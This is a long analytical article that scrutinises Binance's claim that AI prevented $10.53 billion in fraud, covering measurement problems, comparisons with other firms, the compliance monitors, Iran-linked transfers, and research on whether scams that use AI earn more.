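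### From flagged money to saved money

Even if Binance's definition were clear and counted only transactions it had actually stopped, the total would not be the amount it saved. That amount depends on what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody can observe directly for a blocked transaction.

A simple formula separates the problem into parts:

true savings = B × p × c × k

B is the sum that Binance flagged. The precision, p, is the share of that money that was really heading for a fraud. The variable c is the chance that the loss would have gone through without Binance's intervention, and k is the share of the savings left after subtracting money that Binance counted twice or that the victim sent anyway.

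Precision here has to be measured as the share of blocked dollars that were actually fraud, not the share of alarms that were correct. When a customer moves $200,000 to a private wallet from a new phone, the transfer may look exactly like a theft. If Binance stops it, this one false alarm adds as much to the total as a hundred real scams of $2,000 each.

Binance's October release shows how false alarms could get into the figures. When the company rejects a suspicious withdrawal, the customer can try again after additional verification "if it was them". In that case there was no theft to prevent, and the customer gets the money out a few minutes later. Binance doesn't say whether it removes the rejected withdrawal from its total.

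The second factor, c, is below one because many frauds fail without the exchange's help. The seller in a P2P trade might check their bank balance before releasing the coins. A thief with a stolen password might not have the one-time code. A scam victim might talk to a relative and change their mind. If Binance intervenes first, it can count the whole sum even though some of the targets would have lost nothing.

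The third factor, k, covers what happens after Binance blocks a withdrawal. A victim who still trusts the scammer may try again the next day with a smaller amount, or send the money through a bank. If Binance blocks the same $10,000 withdrawal three times, it could record $30,000 in prevented losses for a customer who never had more than $10,000 to lose.

Nobody outside Binance knows these values, so the following examples use assumed ones:

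| Assumptions | p | c | k | True savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | $8.1 billion |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | $3.5 billion |
| Strict | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | $0.9 billion |
| Middle, but with very low precision | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.8 | $0.5 billion |

None of the assumptions in the middle row is extreme, but together they reduce the $10.53 billion by two thirds. The last row uses the precision of 0.08 that the imaginary withdrawal model in the previous section had before a second check raised it to 0.62. Binance's real precision in dollars could be higher or lower than either figure.

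The estimate would be lower still if some customers ignored warnings. If half of the flagged money belonged to customers who received only a warning, and half of that money went to the scammer anyway, a quarter of the supposed savings would disappear. In the middle row, k would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and the true savings from $3.5 billion to about $2.7 billion.

The formula can also underestimate what Binance achieved. Scammers often come back for more, so stopping a first payment of $1,000 may save the victim from sending another $20,000. Blocking one withdrawal from a stolen account may protect the rest of the balance. Some criminals may avoid Binance because its checks are good, and they never appear in its figures. The true savings could exceed $10.5 billion, though that would take a lot of such cases.

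The scale is not absurd either, since the $3.9 billion in prevented scam losses is almost a quarter of the $17 billion that the analysis firm Chainalysis projected for cryptocurrency scams worldwide in 2025, and Binance is the largest exchange. But the $10.5 billion total is a poor measure of how well the defences work, because it rises when criminals attack more often or when Binance stops more honest customers. If Binance values blocked coins at that day's dollar price, the total would also rise with the price of Bitcoin.

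A better measure would be the amount that customers lost despite the checks, as a share of the money they moved. Neither Binance Research's report nor the October release includes it. The closest figure in Binance's 2025 review covers one type of scam, in which criminals pretend to be Binance staff and persuade users to move money into a wallet the criminals control. Reported cases fell from over 600 in January 2025 to below 170 in November, which Binance credits to its own measures and user education. The scammers may have switched to another trick, but this figure at least counts people who reported harm, so a decline is good news.

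### How much of it is due to AI

AI's contribution is the difference between what the whole system saves and what the same company would have saved with its best alternative to AI. Exchanges used fixed rules, blacklists and fraud analysts long before they had a hundred AI models, so even a perfect estimate of the total savings would not measure what AI added.

If rules and staff alone would have saved 60% of the $3.5 billion in the middle row, AI would account for the other $1.4 billion. If they would have saved only 20%, AI would account for $2.8 billion. Binance has published nothing that favours either assumption.

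Binance has changed its description of the system more than it seems to have changed the system itself. In August 2024, it credited its risk management as a whole and described a "hybrid" of AI and manual review. By May 2026, it credited "AI-powered security systems", although employees still called victims, reviewed difficult cases and set the thresholds.

Sometimes there is no sensible way to divide the credit between AI and staff. Suppose a model flags a $20,000 withdrawal, an employee calls the customer, and the customer realises that the "investment adviser" is a fraud. Nobody would have called if the model hadn't flagged the withdrawal, and the customer would have clicked through the warning if nobody had called. The company could therefore truthfully credit the full $20,000 to its AI and also to its staff.

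The 57% in Binance's announcement doesn't answer this question, though many readers probably thought it did. The original figure covered only card decisions and measured "in-house AI model adoption". The remaining 43% could include decisions by models that Binance bought from other companies, so the figure doesn't even separate AI from everything else. Bitcoinist nevertheless wrote that AI drives "close to 60%" of the exchange's fraud controls.

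The card fraud comparison changed in a similar way. Binance Research described the company's advantage over an estimated industry benchmark as "the result" of using more AI. Bitcoinist then wrote that AI had led to a 60% to 70% drop compared with industry averages, which sounds as if Binance once had the average rate and AI brought it down.

Binance could have provided better evidence by publishing its own card fraud rate before and after its AI models' share of card decisions rose from 41% to 57% in a single quarter. Holiday shopping would complicate that comparison, but less than differences in customers complicate the comparison between Binance and an average card company. Binance Research also doesn't explain how it estimated the benchmark, or whether the rates are shares of payments or of dollars. This matters because many small frauds can be a large share of payments but a small share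 of dollars.

### How to measure a loss that didn't happen

Card companies can measure prevented losses with a hold-out. They let through a small random sample of the payments their model would otherwise block, then wait to see which ones the cardholders dispute.

Suppose a company blocks $5 million in payments a month and lets through a random sample, worth $50,000, of payments it would normally have blocked. Over the next few months, cardholders report $20,000 of the sample as fraud. About 40% of the blocked money would probably have gone to fraud as well, so the company saved about $2 million rather than $5 million. The test measures p and c together, since it records actual losses. It doesn't measure k, because a thief whose payment fails may try the same card in another shop.

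A similar test can isolate the AI's contribution. The company switches off the AI model for a random sample of payments but leaves its rules and staff in place. The extra fraud in that sample is what the model would have prevented.

Hold-outs are much harder to justify for cryptocurrency withdrawals. A card company can refund the cardholder after a disputed payment, and the sums are usually small. If an exchange deliberately let suspected scams through, a customer might lose their savings, and the exchange could not reverse the transfer. It could promise to compensate everyone in the sample, or limit the test to small amounts, but small frauds may not resemble large ones.

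A gentler method is to compare withdrawals just above the score that triggers a block with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the block, so losses in the lower group indicate what would have happened in the upper group without it. This adds no risk for customers, because the exchange already lets the lower group through. But the comparison only works near the threshold, so it gives little information about the most obvious frauds. The exchange could also randomly assign borderline customers to a pop-up, a questionnaire or a call, and see which group later reports the fewest losses.

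Following up on warned customers would be simpler still, and Binance already has much of the data. The share of payments that customers report as scams during the 24-hour freeze would give a rough minimum for precision, since some victims don't report because they are ashamed or still believe the scammer. Binance also contacts people who have sent money to frozen scam accounts without reporting it, so it could estimate how many victims don't report.

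For withdrawals to outside addresses, Binance could check after a month whether the customer had sent money to the same address by another route. The blockchain is public, so Binance could see some of these transfers even if they were made elsewhere. It could also call back some of the people who received its 36,000 calls in 2025 and ask whether they had kept their money.

The $10.5 billion figure is not much use without a published definition. Readers need to know whether warnings count, whether Binance removes a sum when the customer turns out to be genuine, and how it counts repeated attempts. For account takeovers, they also need to know whether it counts the amount the thief tried to withdraw or the entire balance, because the difference could be very large.

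### What other organisations report

Other companies also publish large figures with vague definitions. Binance's researchers compared the $10.53 billion with $1.5 billion in fraud losses that AI had prevented at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. They didn't say what period the bank's figure covered or what it included, so the comparison can't show that Binance prevented seven times as much.

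JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has put the benefit of AI across the whole bank at about $2 billion a year, according to Entrepreneur's *JPMorgan Chase Is Saving $2 Billion a Year Using AI*. He said the bank could measure some of it in detail, such as savings from reduced headcount, while some was only better service. Reuters' *JPMorgan says AI helped boost sales, add clients in market turmoil* (2025) reported that AI also helps the bank earn more, for instance through higher sales to wealthy clients. If the $1.5 billion were an annual figure within Dimon's $2 billion, only $500 million would be left for everything else, so the two estimates more likely count different things.

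The closest comparison is Bybit, a rival exchange. In a press release on the fourth quarter of 2025, Bybit said it had flagged $500 million in withdrawals and "intercepted and recovered" $300 million of them, protecting over 4,000 users. This is more informative than a single total because it separates the money Bybit flagged from the money it claims to have saved. Bybit doesn't explain what happened to the other $200 million. Some of it may have been legitimate withdrawals, and some may have gone to scammers. If Binance's $3.9 billion includes the money of everyone who received a warning, the comparable Bybit figure is $500 million.

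Bybit's figures work out at about $75,000 per protected user, compared with about $1,240 at Binance in fiscal 2025. Bybit seems to count people whose large withdrawals it stopped, whereas Binance also counts millions of people who had little or no money at risk at the time. Differences in customers' wealth are unlikely to explain the whole sixtyfold gap.

Bybit reported more than $700 million in blocked losses from over 30,000 withdrawal requests in the first half of 2026, according to an automated summary by AskFuzz (2026). Bybit's own release gives $300 million for the fourth quarter of 2025, so the quarterly average for the first half of 2026 was only about 17% higher. The summary instead gives $300 million as the figure for all of 2025 and calls the increase significant.

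AskFuzz also mentions about $212 million that Bybit's security teams identified as potentially connected to fraud. The summary doesn't make clear whether this was part of the $700 million, so any precision calculated from it is a guess. If it was the part that still looked fraudulent after review, the precision was about 30%. With that precision and the other middle assumptions, Binance's $10.53 billion would shrink to about $1.8 billion. Bybit did publish one measure of the inconvenience to its customers. A first review took 4.7 minutes on average, and 95% of reviews took less than ten.

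Public bodies and trade associations face the same problem. In October 2024, the US Treasury said it had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fiscal year 2024, a total that included mistaken payments as well as fraud. UK Finance, which represents British banks, publishes the amount its members stopped beside the amount criminals stole. The banks still have to estimate what they prevented, but readers can see whether losses are falling, which they can't do with Binance's total.

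### The money that came back

Binance's figure for recovered money is much smaller and much easier to verify. The $12.8 million it recovered for users in 2025 came from 48,000 cases, an average of about $267 each. An auditor could pick a hundred of these cases and check whether the customers received their refunds.

The sum equals about 0.3% of the $3.9 billion in scam losses that Binance said it prevented in the same year. It is small partly because Binance can return only money it can still access, usually in a scammer's Binance account. Binance says the police often have the main responsibility for tracing coins that have left the exchange.

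Successful recoveries rose about fivefold in a year, from 800 a month in 2024 to over 4,000, but the amount recovered grew by only 41%, so the average recovery must have fallen from about $950 to $267. Binance may have got better at returning small sums that it used to ignore, which would help the people who lost them even though it adds little to the total. It may also have started to count cases differently, as it apparently did with prevented losses.

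Binance reports several other sums as recoveries, but most of them have little to do with scam victims. IPS lists $17 million in scam proceeds recovered for more than 80,000 victims across 2025 and into 2026, which seems to continue the $12.8 million count. It also lists $114 million from hacks of other companies in 2025, though this includes money that Binance froze but may not have returned. The largest sum, $8.2 billion, is close to the headline total, but it is cryptocurrency that users had sent by mistake and involved no fraud.

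## Has anyone outside Binance checked its controls?

No auditor, regulator or independent researcher appears to have published a check of the $10.53 billion. TheCCPress, a small trade site, warned that nobody had independently verified the total.

Outsiders have mostly examined whether criminals can move money through Binance. Their findings are weak evidence of how well the company protects its customers from scams, because a money launderer uses their own account, passes the face check and wants the transfer to go through. Nobody complains afterwards, so Binance doesn't get the victim reports that its fraud models can learn from.

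### The guilty plea and the monitors

In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking laws on money laundering and sanctions, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Prosecutors said it had facilitated billions of dollars in illegal transactions involving users in countries such as Iran, Cuba and Syria. Zhao, then its chief executive, also pleaded guilty and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

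The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, reached its own settlement with Binance. Its *Consent Order* (2023) covers conduct from 14 July 2017, in the month Binance opened, to 30 July 2023. That conduct predates the period covered by the $10.53 billion figure, so the case is weak evidence about Binance's current controls.

The settlement also placed two outside monitors over the company, starting in 2024. Frances McLeod of the consulting firm Forensic Risk Alliance (FRA) reports to the Justice Department, and Sharon Cohen Levin of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports to FinCEN. According to FRA's *Binance*, a page about the appointment, McLeod has a three-year term and assesses whether Binance complies with laws on money laundering and US sanctions. The description doesn't mention scams against customers, so even a favorable report from McLeod might not address the $10.53 billion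 figure.

For a while it was unclear whether the monitors were still working. In September 2025, the Justice Department was in talks with Binance about ending its monitorship early, according to PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement*. The department had already released three other companies from theirs. *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors* (Weiss, 2026) reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked the Justice Department and the Treasury about the monitors' status in April, and that neither monitor had spoken publicly about the allegations then surrounding Binance. A month later, Representatives Casten and Meeks (2026) wrote to the monitors directly.

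At least one monitorship continued. In April, the Treasury asked Binance for staff interviews and records, and the company replied that it was giving the monitor "full cooperation and transparency", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). On 24 September, *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) described the exchange as still under a court-ordered monitor. McLeod's original term would last into 2027. Neither monitor appears to have published any findings.

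Tysen Duva, who heads the Justice Department's criminal division, said in October 2026 that officials were examining whether Binance had kept to the 2023 agreement. He did not say that Binance had broken it. A breach could revive the old charges and lead to billions of dollars in further fines, according to The Straits Times' *US Justice Department scrutinises Binance compliance with 2023 settlement deal*.

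Regulators elsewhere have also concentrated on money laundering. In August 2025, Australia's financial crime agency, AUSTRAC, ordered Binance's Australian business to appoint an external auditor, citing serious concerns about its controls against money laundering and terrorist financing. Binance's licence in Abu Dhabi is more relevant to scams, because the rules there include consumer protection, as SMEStreet's *Binance 2025 Report Tracks Crypto Adoption and Trading Activity* notes. But a licence shows only that a company met the conditions for operating, not that the regulator checked the company's estimate of prevented losses.

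### The Iranian money

The most detailed evidence about Binance's recent controls came from its own staff. In a February Fortune article, *Binance fires top investigators who claim to have uncovered evidence*, Schwartz and Weiss (2026) reported that company investigators had traced more than $1 billion to entities tied to Iran. The entities received the money through Binance between March 2024 and August 2025 in Tether, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar.

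Starting in late 2025, Binance dismissed at least five investigators who had reported these findings internally. Fortune could not determine why. Binance replied that it had fired nobody for reporting possible sanctions violations, and that an internal review with legal advice had found no evidence that it broke sanctions law in these transactions.

The New York Times reported that people in Iran had accessed more than 1,500 Binance accounts in a year, and that about $1.7 billion had flowed from two accounts to Iranian entities with links to terrorist groups, according to Hindustan Times' *US moves to forfeit over $61 million in cryptocurrency*. The Wall Street Journal reported that a trading company, Hexa Whale, had sent about $500 million to a network of wallets that Binance's investigators called "Entity A". Another company involved, Blessed Trust, denied knowingly helping anyone evade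 sanctions, according to Invezz's *Binance disputes media claims over $1.7B Iran-linked transactions* (2026).

Binance answered that only about $24 million had ultimately reached wallets tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and that it had closed the accounts connected to the network, according to Finance Magnates' *U.S. Justice Department Launches Inquiry Into $1B Iran-Tied Transfers at Binance*. The two sums don't necessarily conflict. The larger one seems to count everything sent to the network, and the smaller one only what Binance could trace to a particular final owner.

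In September 2026, US prosecutors' allegations matched much of the investigators' account. They sought forfeiture of $61 million and alleged that Blessed Trust and Hexa Whale had used Binance accounts to launder Iranian oil money. They also used the name "Entity A" for a set of wallets that had received and distributed more than $1.5 billion, according to The Block's *US DOJ seeks $61 million in crypto proceeds from illicit Iranian oil* (2026).

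These are allegations in a civil case, and prosecutors did not accuse Binance of wrongdoing. According to The Straits Times' *DOJ says millions in Iran oil proceeds laundered on Binance*, Binance said that it permitted no transactions with sanctioned people and had removed both companies before the press reports. Still, the allegations make the investigators' central finding harder to dismiss as a mistake.

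The case is some evidence that Binance's controls work, since its own staff found the money. But Fortune reported that more than $1 billion had moved over about eighteen months, a long time for a company overseen by two monitors.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Iran-linked funds were still moving through Binance in 2026, and that an Iranian financier had used the exchange for $850 million in transactions over the previous two years. Binance has repeatedly called such reports inaccurate and has sued the newspaper, according to Protos' *US seizes $61M of Iranian crypto profits allegedly laundered through Binance*.

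Staff who worked on sanctions, investigations and financial crime monitoring have also left. Binance described the departures as "natural turnover and performance management", according to PYMNTS's *Binance Sees Wave of Senior Compliance Staff Departures* (2026). The same article reported that a federal judge had dismissed a lawsuit accusing Binance and Zhao of helping to move funds to terrorist groups, because the plaintiffs had not shown a link between Zhao, Binance and terrorist activity.

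### Other suspicious accounts

*Coin Laundry*, an investigation published by ICIJ and 37 media partners on 17 November 2025, traced money into Binance. It found that Binance accounts had received more than $400 million from Huione Group, a Cambodian firm that the US Treasury has flagged for large-scale money laundering. ICIJ also reported that another $900 million came in 2025 from a platform that North Korean hackers were using to launder stolen funds.

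Binance told ICIJ that the technology doesn't allow it to block deposits, and that its compliance department investigates users who deal with Huione. Anyone can send coins to any address on a blockchain, but Binance can freeze them once they arrive. How much of the $400 million in deposits it froze therefore matters more than whether it could have refused them. A spokesperson told DL News that it was "categorically false" that Binance turned a blind eye to crime.

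On 1 December 2026, The New York Times reported that an executive who had overseen part of Binance's Latin American business had exchanged hundreds of thousands of dollars with users whose transactions were linked to suspected drug trafficking. The newspaper found no evidence of criminal charges, and Binance's internal investigation did not establish a motive, according to International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026).

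The timing reveals more about Binance's controls than the sums do. World Journal's *紐時：幣安觸犯反洗錢法3年後 仍為販毒集團、伊朗軍方提供便利*, a Chinese-language summary of the investigation, reports that Binance had known for more than a year about the executive's part in some suspicious transactions and had named the executive to US authorities in response to subpoenas. But it restricted the account only in June 2026, when an investigator began to examine the transactions. A member of the audit team then wrote that handing over the executive's work might take three months. Binance said it dismissed the executive on 19 August and passed its report to the Justice Department.

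If this account is right, Binance had the information but was slow to act on it, which a better detection model would not have fixed.

More records may come out in 2027. Blumenthal, who is expected to chair the Senate's investigations subcommittee, has given Binance until 4 January to hand over documents, after complaining that its earlier answers were inadequate. Binance said it takes its legal obligations seriously and will cooperate with regulators, according to CoinGape's *Blumenthal Gives Binance, Tether, and Trump Crypto Firms January 4 Deadline*.

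### The 96% fall in illicit exposure

Binance often answers such reports with its own statistics. Its researchers wrote in 2026 that its AI initiatives and models had reduced "illicit fund exposure by 96%". The number comes from *Unpacking the Decline in Illicit Crypto Use* (2025), a blog post Binance published the day the *Coin Laundry* investigation appeared.

The post compares January 2023 with June 2025, using data from Chainalysis and TRM Labs, two firms that identify who owns blockchain wallets. For the Chainalysis figure, Binance added up the money that moved directly between its exchange and wallets in certain criminal categories, then divided it by all money flowing into and out of the exchange. The last row of the table is not in the post. It is calculated from the other figures, assuming that the reported decreases are in the share.

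| | Chainalysis data | TRM Labs data |
|---|---|---|
| Binance's illicit share, June 2025 | 0.007% | 0.016% |
| Average of the next six exchanges | 0.018% | 0.023% |
| Binance's fall since January 2023 | 96% | 98% |
| Implied share in January 2023 | about 0.18% | about 0.8% |

Both datasets show that the share fell steeply, but one implies a starting share more than four times the other's. Binance also measures its progress from January 2023, which is within the period covered by FinCEN's penalty order.

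Binance amended the post two days after publishing it to make clear that it had done the analysis itself, but kept the statement that Chainalysis and TRM Labs "confirm" its low exposure. Chainalysis said publicly that it had not conducted the analysis. TRM Labs told ICIJ that its work did not include comparisons with other exchanges, and told DL News (*Chainalysis hits back at Binance over illicit crypto analysis*) that the data came from a custom dataset it had provided to Binance.

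The Chainalysis and TRM figures both leave out hacks. TRM's includes ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, but Chainalysis's does not. Binance said that such categories need different methods and that data providers define them differently, but that it was open to including more of them in future. Yet in the same blog post, Binance gives ransomware and hacks as examples of "direct exposure", so an ordinary reader would assume that it had counted them.

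The word "direct" also excludes coins that a criminal sends to a personal wallet and from there to Binance, as Chainalysis pointed out. Adding a wallet is easy, so some of the 96% may reflect launderers who started taking this extra step. Binance relied on the same distinction in 2022, when it told Reuters that a reporter had confused direct with indirect exposure to dark-web markets, according to Fortune (2022).

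A share can also fall because the total grows. If criminal money entering an exchange stays at $10 million a month while all flows rise from $10 billion to $100 billion, the illicit share drops by 90%. Growth alone is unlikely to explain Binance's 96% figure, since total flows would have had to increase 25-fold. If they had tripled, the dollar amount would still have fallen by 88%. Binance could have removed the doubt by publishing the dollar amounts.

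The $400 million from Huione is a large sum, but it is only about 0.001% of Binance's reported trading volume for 2025, which averaged more than $90 billion a day, or about $33 trillion a year. Binance probably didn't use trading volume as its denominator, because most trades take place inside the exchange and never appear on a blockchain. However, the post mentions trading volume in the same passage as the 96% and gives no figure for total flows.

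Recent months also tend to look cleaner than they were, because analysts can count a wallet as criminal only after identifying it, which may take years. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis gave a lower total for the latest year than for the year before, but expected the new total to overtake the earlier one as it identified more wallets. Binance published its comparison almost three years after January 2023 but only five months after June 2025, so analysts had had much less time to identify the later month's criminal wallets. The Iranian transfers in June 2025 would count only if the data firms had already connected the wallets to Iran.

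Binance's direct dealings with known criminals probably did fall, since it had paid a huge fine and hired hundreds of compliance staff. But crediting AI with the 96% drop is hard to justify, because Binance wrote in the same post that its improvement exceeded the average of the other six exchanges by only four to five percentage points. Its competitors' exposure must therefore have fallen by roughly 91% to 94%. Binance had about half as much of its original exposure left as they did, which is a real advantage, but most of the fall happened across the industry.

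Addresses associated with crime received at least $154 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 162% more than the year before, according to ThaiCERT's *Cybercrime Involving Cryptocurrency Reaches Record High in 2025* (2026). Sanctioned entities were a major cause of the increase.

Even if calculated perfectly, the 96% figure would mostly measure whether Binance transacts with known criminals. Scams are one of the categories, so payments from Binance customers to known scam wallets should count. But the share combines these payments with sanctions cases and terrorist financing, and it misses scammers whose wallets nobody has identified.

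### What the police can confirm

The best outside evidence that Binance helps scam victims comes from its work with police. In spring 2026, it took part in Operation Atlantic, a week-long effort that the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) hosted with the US Secret Service and two Canadian agencies. The participants looked for victims of approval phishing, in which a criminal uses a fake investment offer to persuade someone to approve access to their wallet.

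Binance (2026) says the operation identified more than 20,000 victims in the UK, Canada and the United States and froze over $12 million in suspected criminal proceeds. Binance sent investigators to the NCA's London headquarters, where they helped identify thousands of the victims and found scam websites that were still active. Its press release quotes Miles Bonfield, an NCA deputy director, as saying the operation had safeguarded thousands of people. In the quotation, he praises the work with "international partners" but does not mention Binance.

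This is evidence that Binance has skilled investigators and is willing to help people who may not be its customers, but it doesn't test the AI checks behind the $10.53 billion. The police froze nothing in Binance accounts because the criminals kept the money elsewhere. Victims of approval phishing also lose coins from wallets that Binance may be unable to lock.

Binance was also the first exchange to join a programme run by the blockchain network TRON, TRM Labs and Tether's issuer. Binance Research credits the programme with freezing $6 million from a "pig-butchering" scam, in which a criminal spends weeks gaining someone's trust before proposing an investment. The issuer can freeze its coins in any wallet, even after they have left an exchange.

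The $131 million that Binance helped authorities confiscate in 2025 is a larger sum, and outsiders could check it because the agencies involved should have their own records. However, the company describes the money only as "illicit funds". Some of it may have come from scams and some from drug sales or hacks, so the total can't show how much the seizures helped defrauded customers. Binance also has its own interest in some seizures. According to Financiarul's *SUA cer confiscarea a peste 1,1 miliarde de dolari în criptomonede blocate* (2026), it agreed to a freeze on more than $1.1 billion that US prosecutors have linked to the October theft from the exchange.

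In the same interview, Duva, whose division is reviewing whether Binance kept to its settlement, praised the company and others in the industry for helping the US stop scams and fraud. The praise is some evidence that Binance helped, because Duva has no obvious reason to flatter the company, but Duva gave no figures for how much fraud it had helped to stop.

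## Do scams that use AI earn more?

Scams linked to sellers of AI tools take about 4.5 times as much money as other scams, according to Chainalysis. Binance Research used this ratio and several other outside figures to argue that exchanges must spend more on AI defences. But the ratio is weak evidence that AI causes the difference, because large, well-organised gangs earn more and are more likely to buy AI tools.

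Most of the scam figures in Binance's report come from Chainalysis, which published them in January 2026. The exception is the 88% of detected deepfake fraud that Binance attributes to cryptocurrency. Binance named no source for that figure, but it appears in *Global Deepfake Incidents Surge Tenfold from 2022 to 2023*, a press release from Sumsub, which sells identity checks.

| Figure in Binance's report | First source | What it measured |
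|---|---|---|
| AI scams take 4.5 times the money and generate 9 times the transactions | Chainalysis, January 2026 | Scams that had paid known sellers of AI tools, compared with all other scams |
| Impersonation rose 1,400% | Chainalysis, January 2026 | Growth from 2024 to 2025, with or without AI |
| Scams took $17 billion | Chainalysis, January 2026 | A projection for 2025, based on $14 billion found so far |
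| Cryptocurrency has 88% of deepfake fraud | Sumsub, November 2023 | Deepfakes that Sumsub itself detected in 2023 |

### How Chainalysis identifies an AI scam

Chainalysis identifies a scam's wallets by combining blockchain records with other public information, then checks whether those wallets have paid known sellers of AI tools. Many are Chinese vendors on the messaging app Telegram who offer face-swap software, deepfakes and language models for cryptocurrency. Scams that have paid such a seller go into the AI group, and all others form the comparison group.

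Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, presented the results to a US Senate committee on behalf of Chainalysis:

| | Scams linked to AI sellers | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total taken per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers a day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

A few very large scams could produce the gap in the first row, but not the gap in the second. Half of the AI-linked scams earned more than the median and half earned less, so the typical one did take in more per day.

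Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This check is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the AI-linked scams earned more by collecting more payments, not larger ones. That fits Burns Koven's argument that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once. Burns Koven also argued that AI makes the larger scams more persuasive, but these numbers do little to support that.

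Binance's summary called AI scams "4.5x more profitable", but Chainalysis measured revenue. A gang that pays for software, staff and money laundering could have much higher revenue than a lone scammer without making 4.5 times the profit.

The comparison group also contains scams that use AI. Burns Koven acknowledged that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which are not recorded on a blockchain. If AI increases a scam's earnings, these scams raise the comparison group's average, and the true advantage is larger than the ratio.

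Another bias works in the opposite direction. The more of a gang's wallets Chainalysis has identified, the more of the gang's income it can see, and the more likely it is to find a payment to an AI seller. Gangs with more identified wallets would therefore tend to look both richer and more likely to use AI.

### Would these gangs have earned more anyway?

Suppose there are 1,000 scams. A hundred are large operations that take $5 million each, and the other 900 take $500,000 each. Sixty of the large scams and forty of the small ones use AI tools that don't increase their earnings. The scams that use AI still average $3.2 million, about 4.6 times the $700,000 average for the others.

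Other figures in the same testimony suggest that something like this is happening. Scams that bought phishing kits (ready-made sets of fake websites and messages) were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. It is much more likely that serious criminal businesses buy kits and amateurs often don't than that the kits themselves cause such a large difference. If they did, almost any small scammer could earn hundreds of times more by buying one.

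The Chinese-language markets that sell AI software also sell lists of potential victims and carry advertisements from money launderers. A gang that goes there for a face-swap program can easily find everything else it needs. Chainalysis may therefore be measuring the advantage of using a professional criminal market, including its AI tools.

DL News' *Scammers' use of AI to steal crypto will ramp up 'exponentially'* reported Chainalysis's finding that the revenue of AI scam service sellers had grown by 1,900% since 2021. This is some evidence that the tools are useful, since criminals would probably not keep buying tools that didn't work, but they might buy them to save on wages rather than to deceive more people.

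Chainalysis could use data it already has to test whether AI increases scam revenue. Because blockchain payments are dated, it could compare each gang's revenue before and after its first AI purchase with that of similar gangs that bought no AI. Burns Koven presented no such comparison. Chainalysis also sells an AI scam-detection product, which the testimony recommends to Congress, so the company benefits if people believe that AI has made scams far more dangerous.

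### Experiments on AI deception

Experiments avoid the problem of gang size because researchers decide who receives the AI version. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of phishing email on 101 participants in total. The link was clicked by 12% of those who received generic phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails an AI system produced without help, and 56% for AI emails with some human involvement.

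AI therefore matched the experts but didn't beat them. It could still make a gang much richer, because it can write more personal emails a day than an expert can. This fits the Chainalysis data, in which AI-linked scams collected more payments than other scams, but each payment was roughly the same size.

AI may have a bigger advantage in long conversations, which romance and investment scams depend on. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues had participants exchange messages for a week with human operators and an AI agent, without telling them which was which. The AI got 46% of participants to comply with a request, compared with 18% for the humans. The study was small, and agreeing to a harmless request is very different from sending a stranger your savings.

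*People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a clone for the real person's voice about 80% of the time. It did not test whether a cloned voice would persuade anyone to pay.

Scammers can be very persuasive with or without AI. According to Burns Koven, when a cryptocurrency company warns that a payment is going to a scammer, customers send the money anyway "more often than not". She gave no exact rate, but Binance's prevented-loss total may include money that many such customers went on to send.

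### What American victims report

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 181,565 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that mentioned cryptocurrency, with losses of $11.366 billion. Of these, 8,712 also mentioned AI, with losses of $741.6 million.

The cryptocurrency complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $85,000, compared with $61,000 for those that didn't, a ratio of 1.4. Another table in the same report lists only 7,623 complaints that involved both AI and cryptocurrency, with losses of $658.7 million, but the ratio is almost the same.

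Even this smaller gap may partly reflect the type of scam. Victims mention AI especially often in investment fraud, where losses are large. The report doesn't break down cryptocurrency complaints finely enough to correct for this, but it does so for complaints of all kinds:

| Type of fraud | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, AI not mentioned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $224,000 | $122,000 | 1.8 |
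| Investment | $145,000 | $117,000 | 1.2 |
| Tech or customer support | $34,000 | $45,000 | 0.8 |
| Confidence or romance | $30,000 | $40,000 | 0.8 |

In business email compromise, a criminal uses a hacked or imitated email account to get a company to send money. The high ratio for this type of fraud is based on only 135 complaints that mentioned AI, so a few large cases could explain it. In romance and tech support fraud, victims who mentioned AI lost less than those who didn't.

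These averages don't contradict the 4.5 ratio, because the FBI measures the loss per complaint and Chainalysis measures the revenue per scam. A gang that used AI to find nine times as many victims could earn much more even if each victim lost the same amount as before.

The FBI's AI label is also crude. It covers any complaint that mentions AI, so it could include a complaint from someone who fell for a fake "AI trading robot" run entirely by people. It misses victims who never realised they were talking to a machine, and the FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved.

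Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 6.5% of the cryptocurrency losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Jakobson's *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year* reports a far higher share from Chainalysis: 60% of the money sent to known scam wallets went to scammers who used AI, up from just over 20% in 2024. The headline misdescribes this rise in AI users' share of the money as a rise in the number of scams. The two figures differ so much mainly because the FBI's depends on what victims noticed, while Chainalysis's depends on what the company knows about the scammers.

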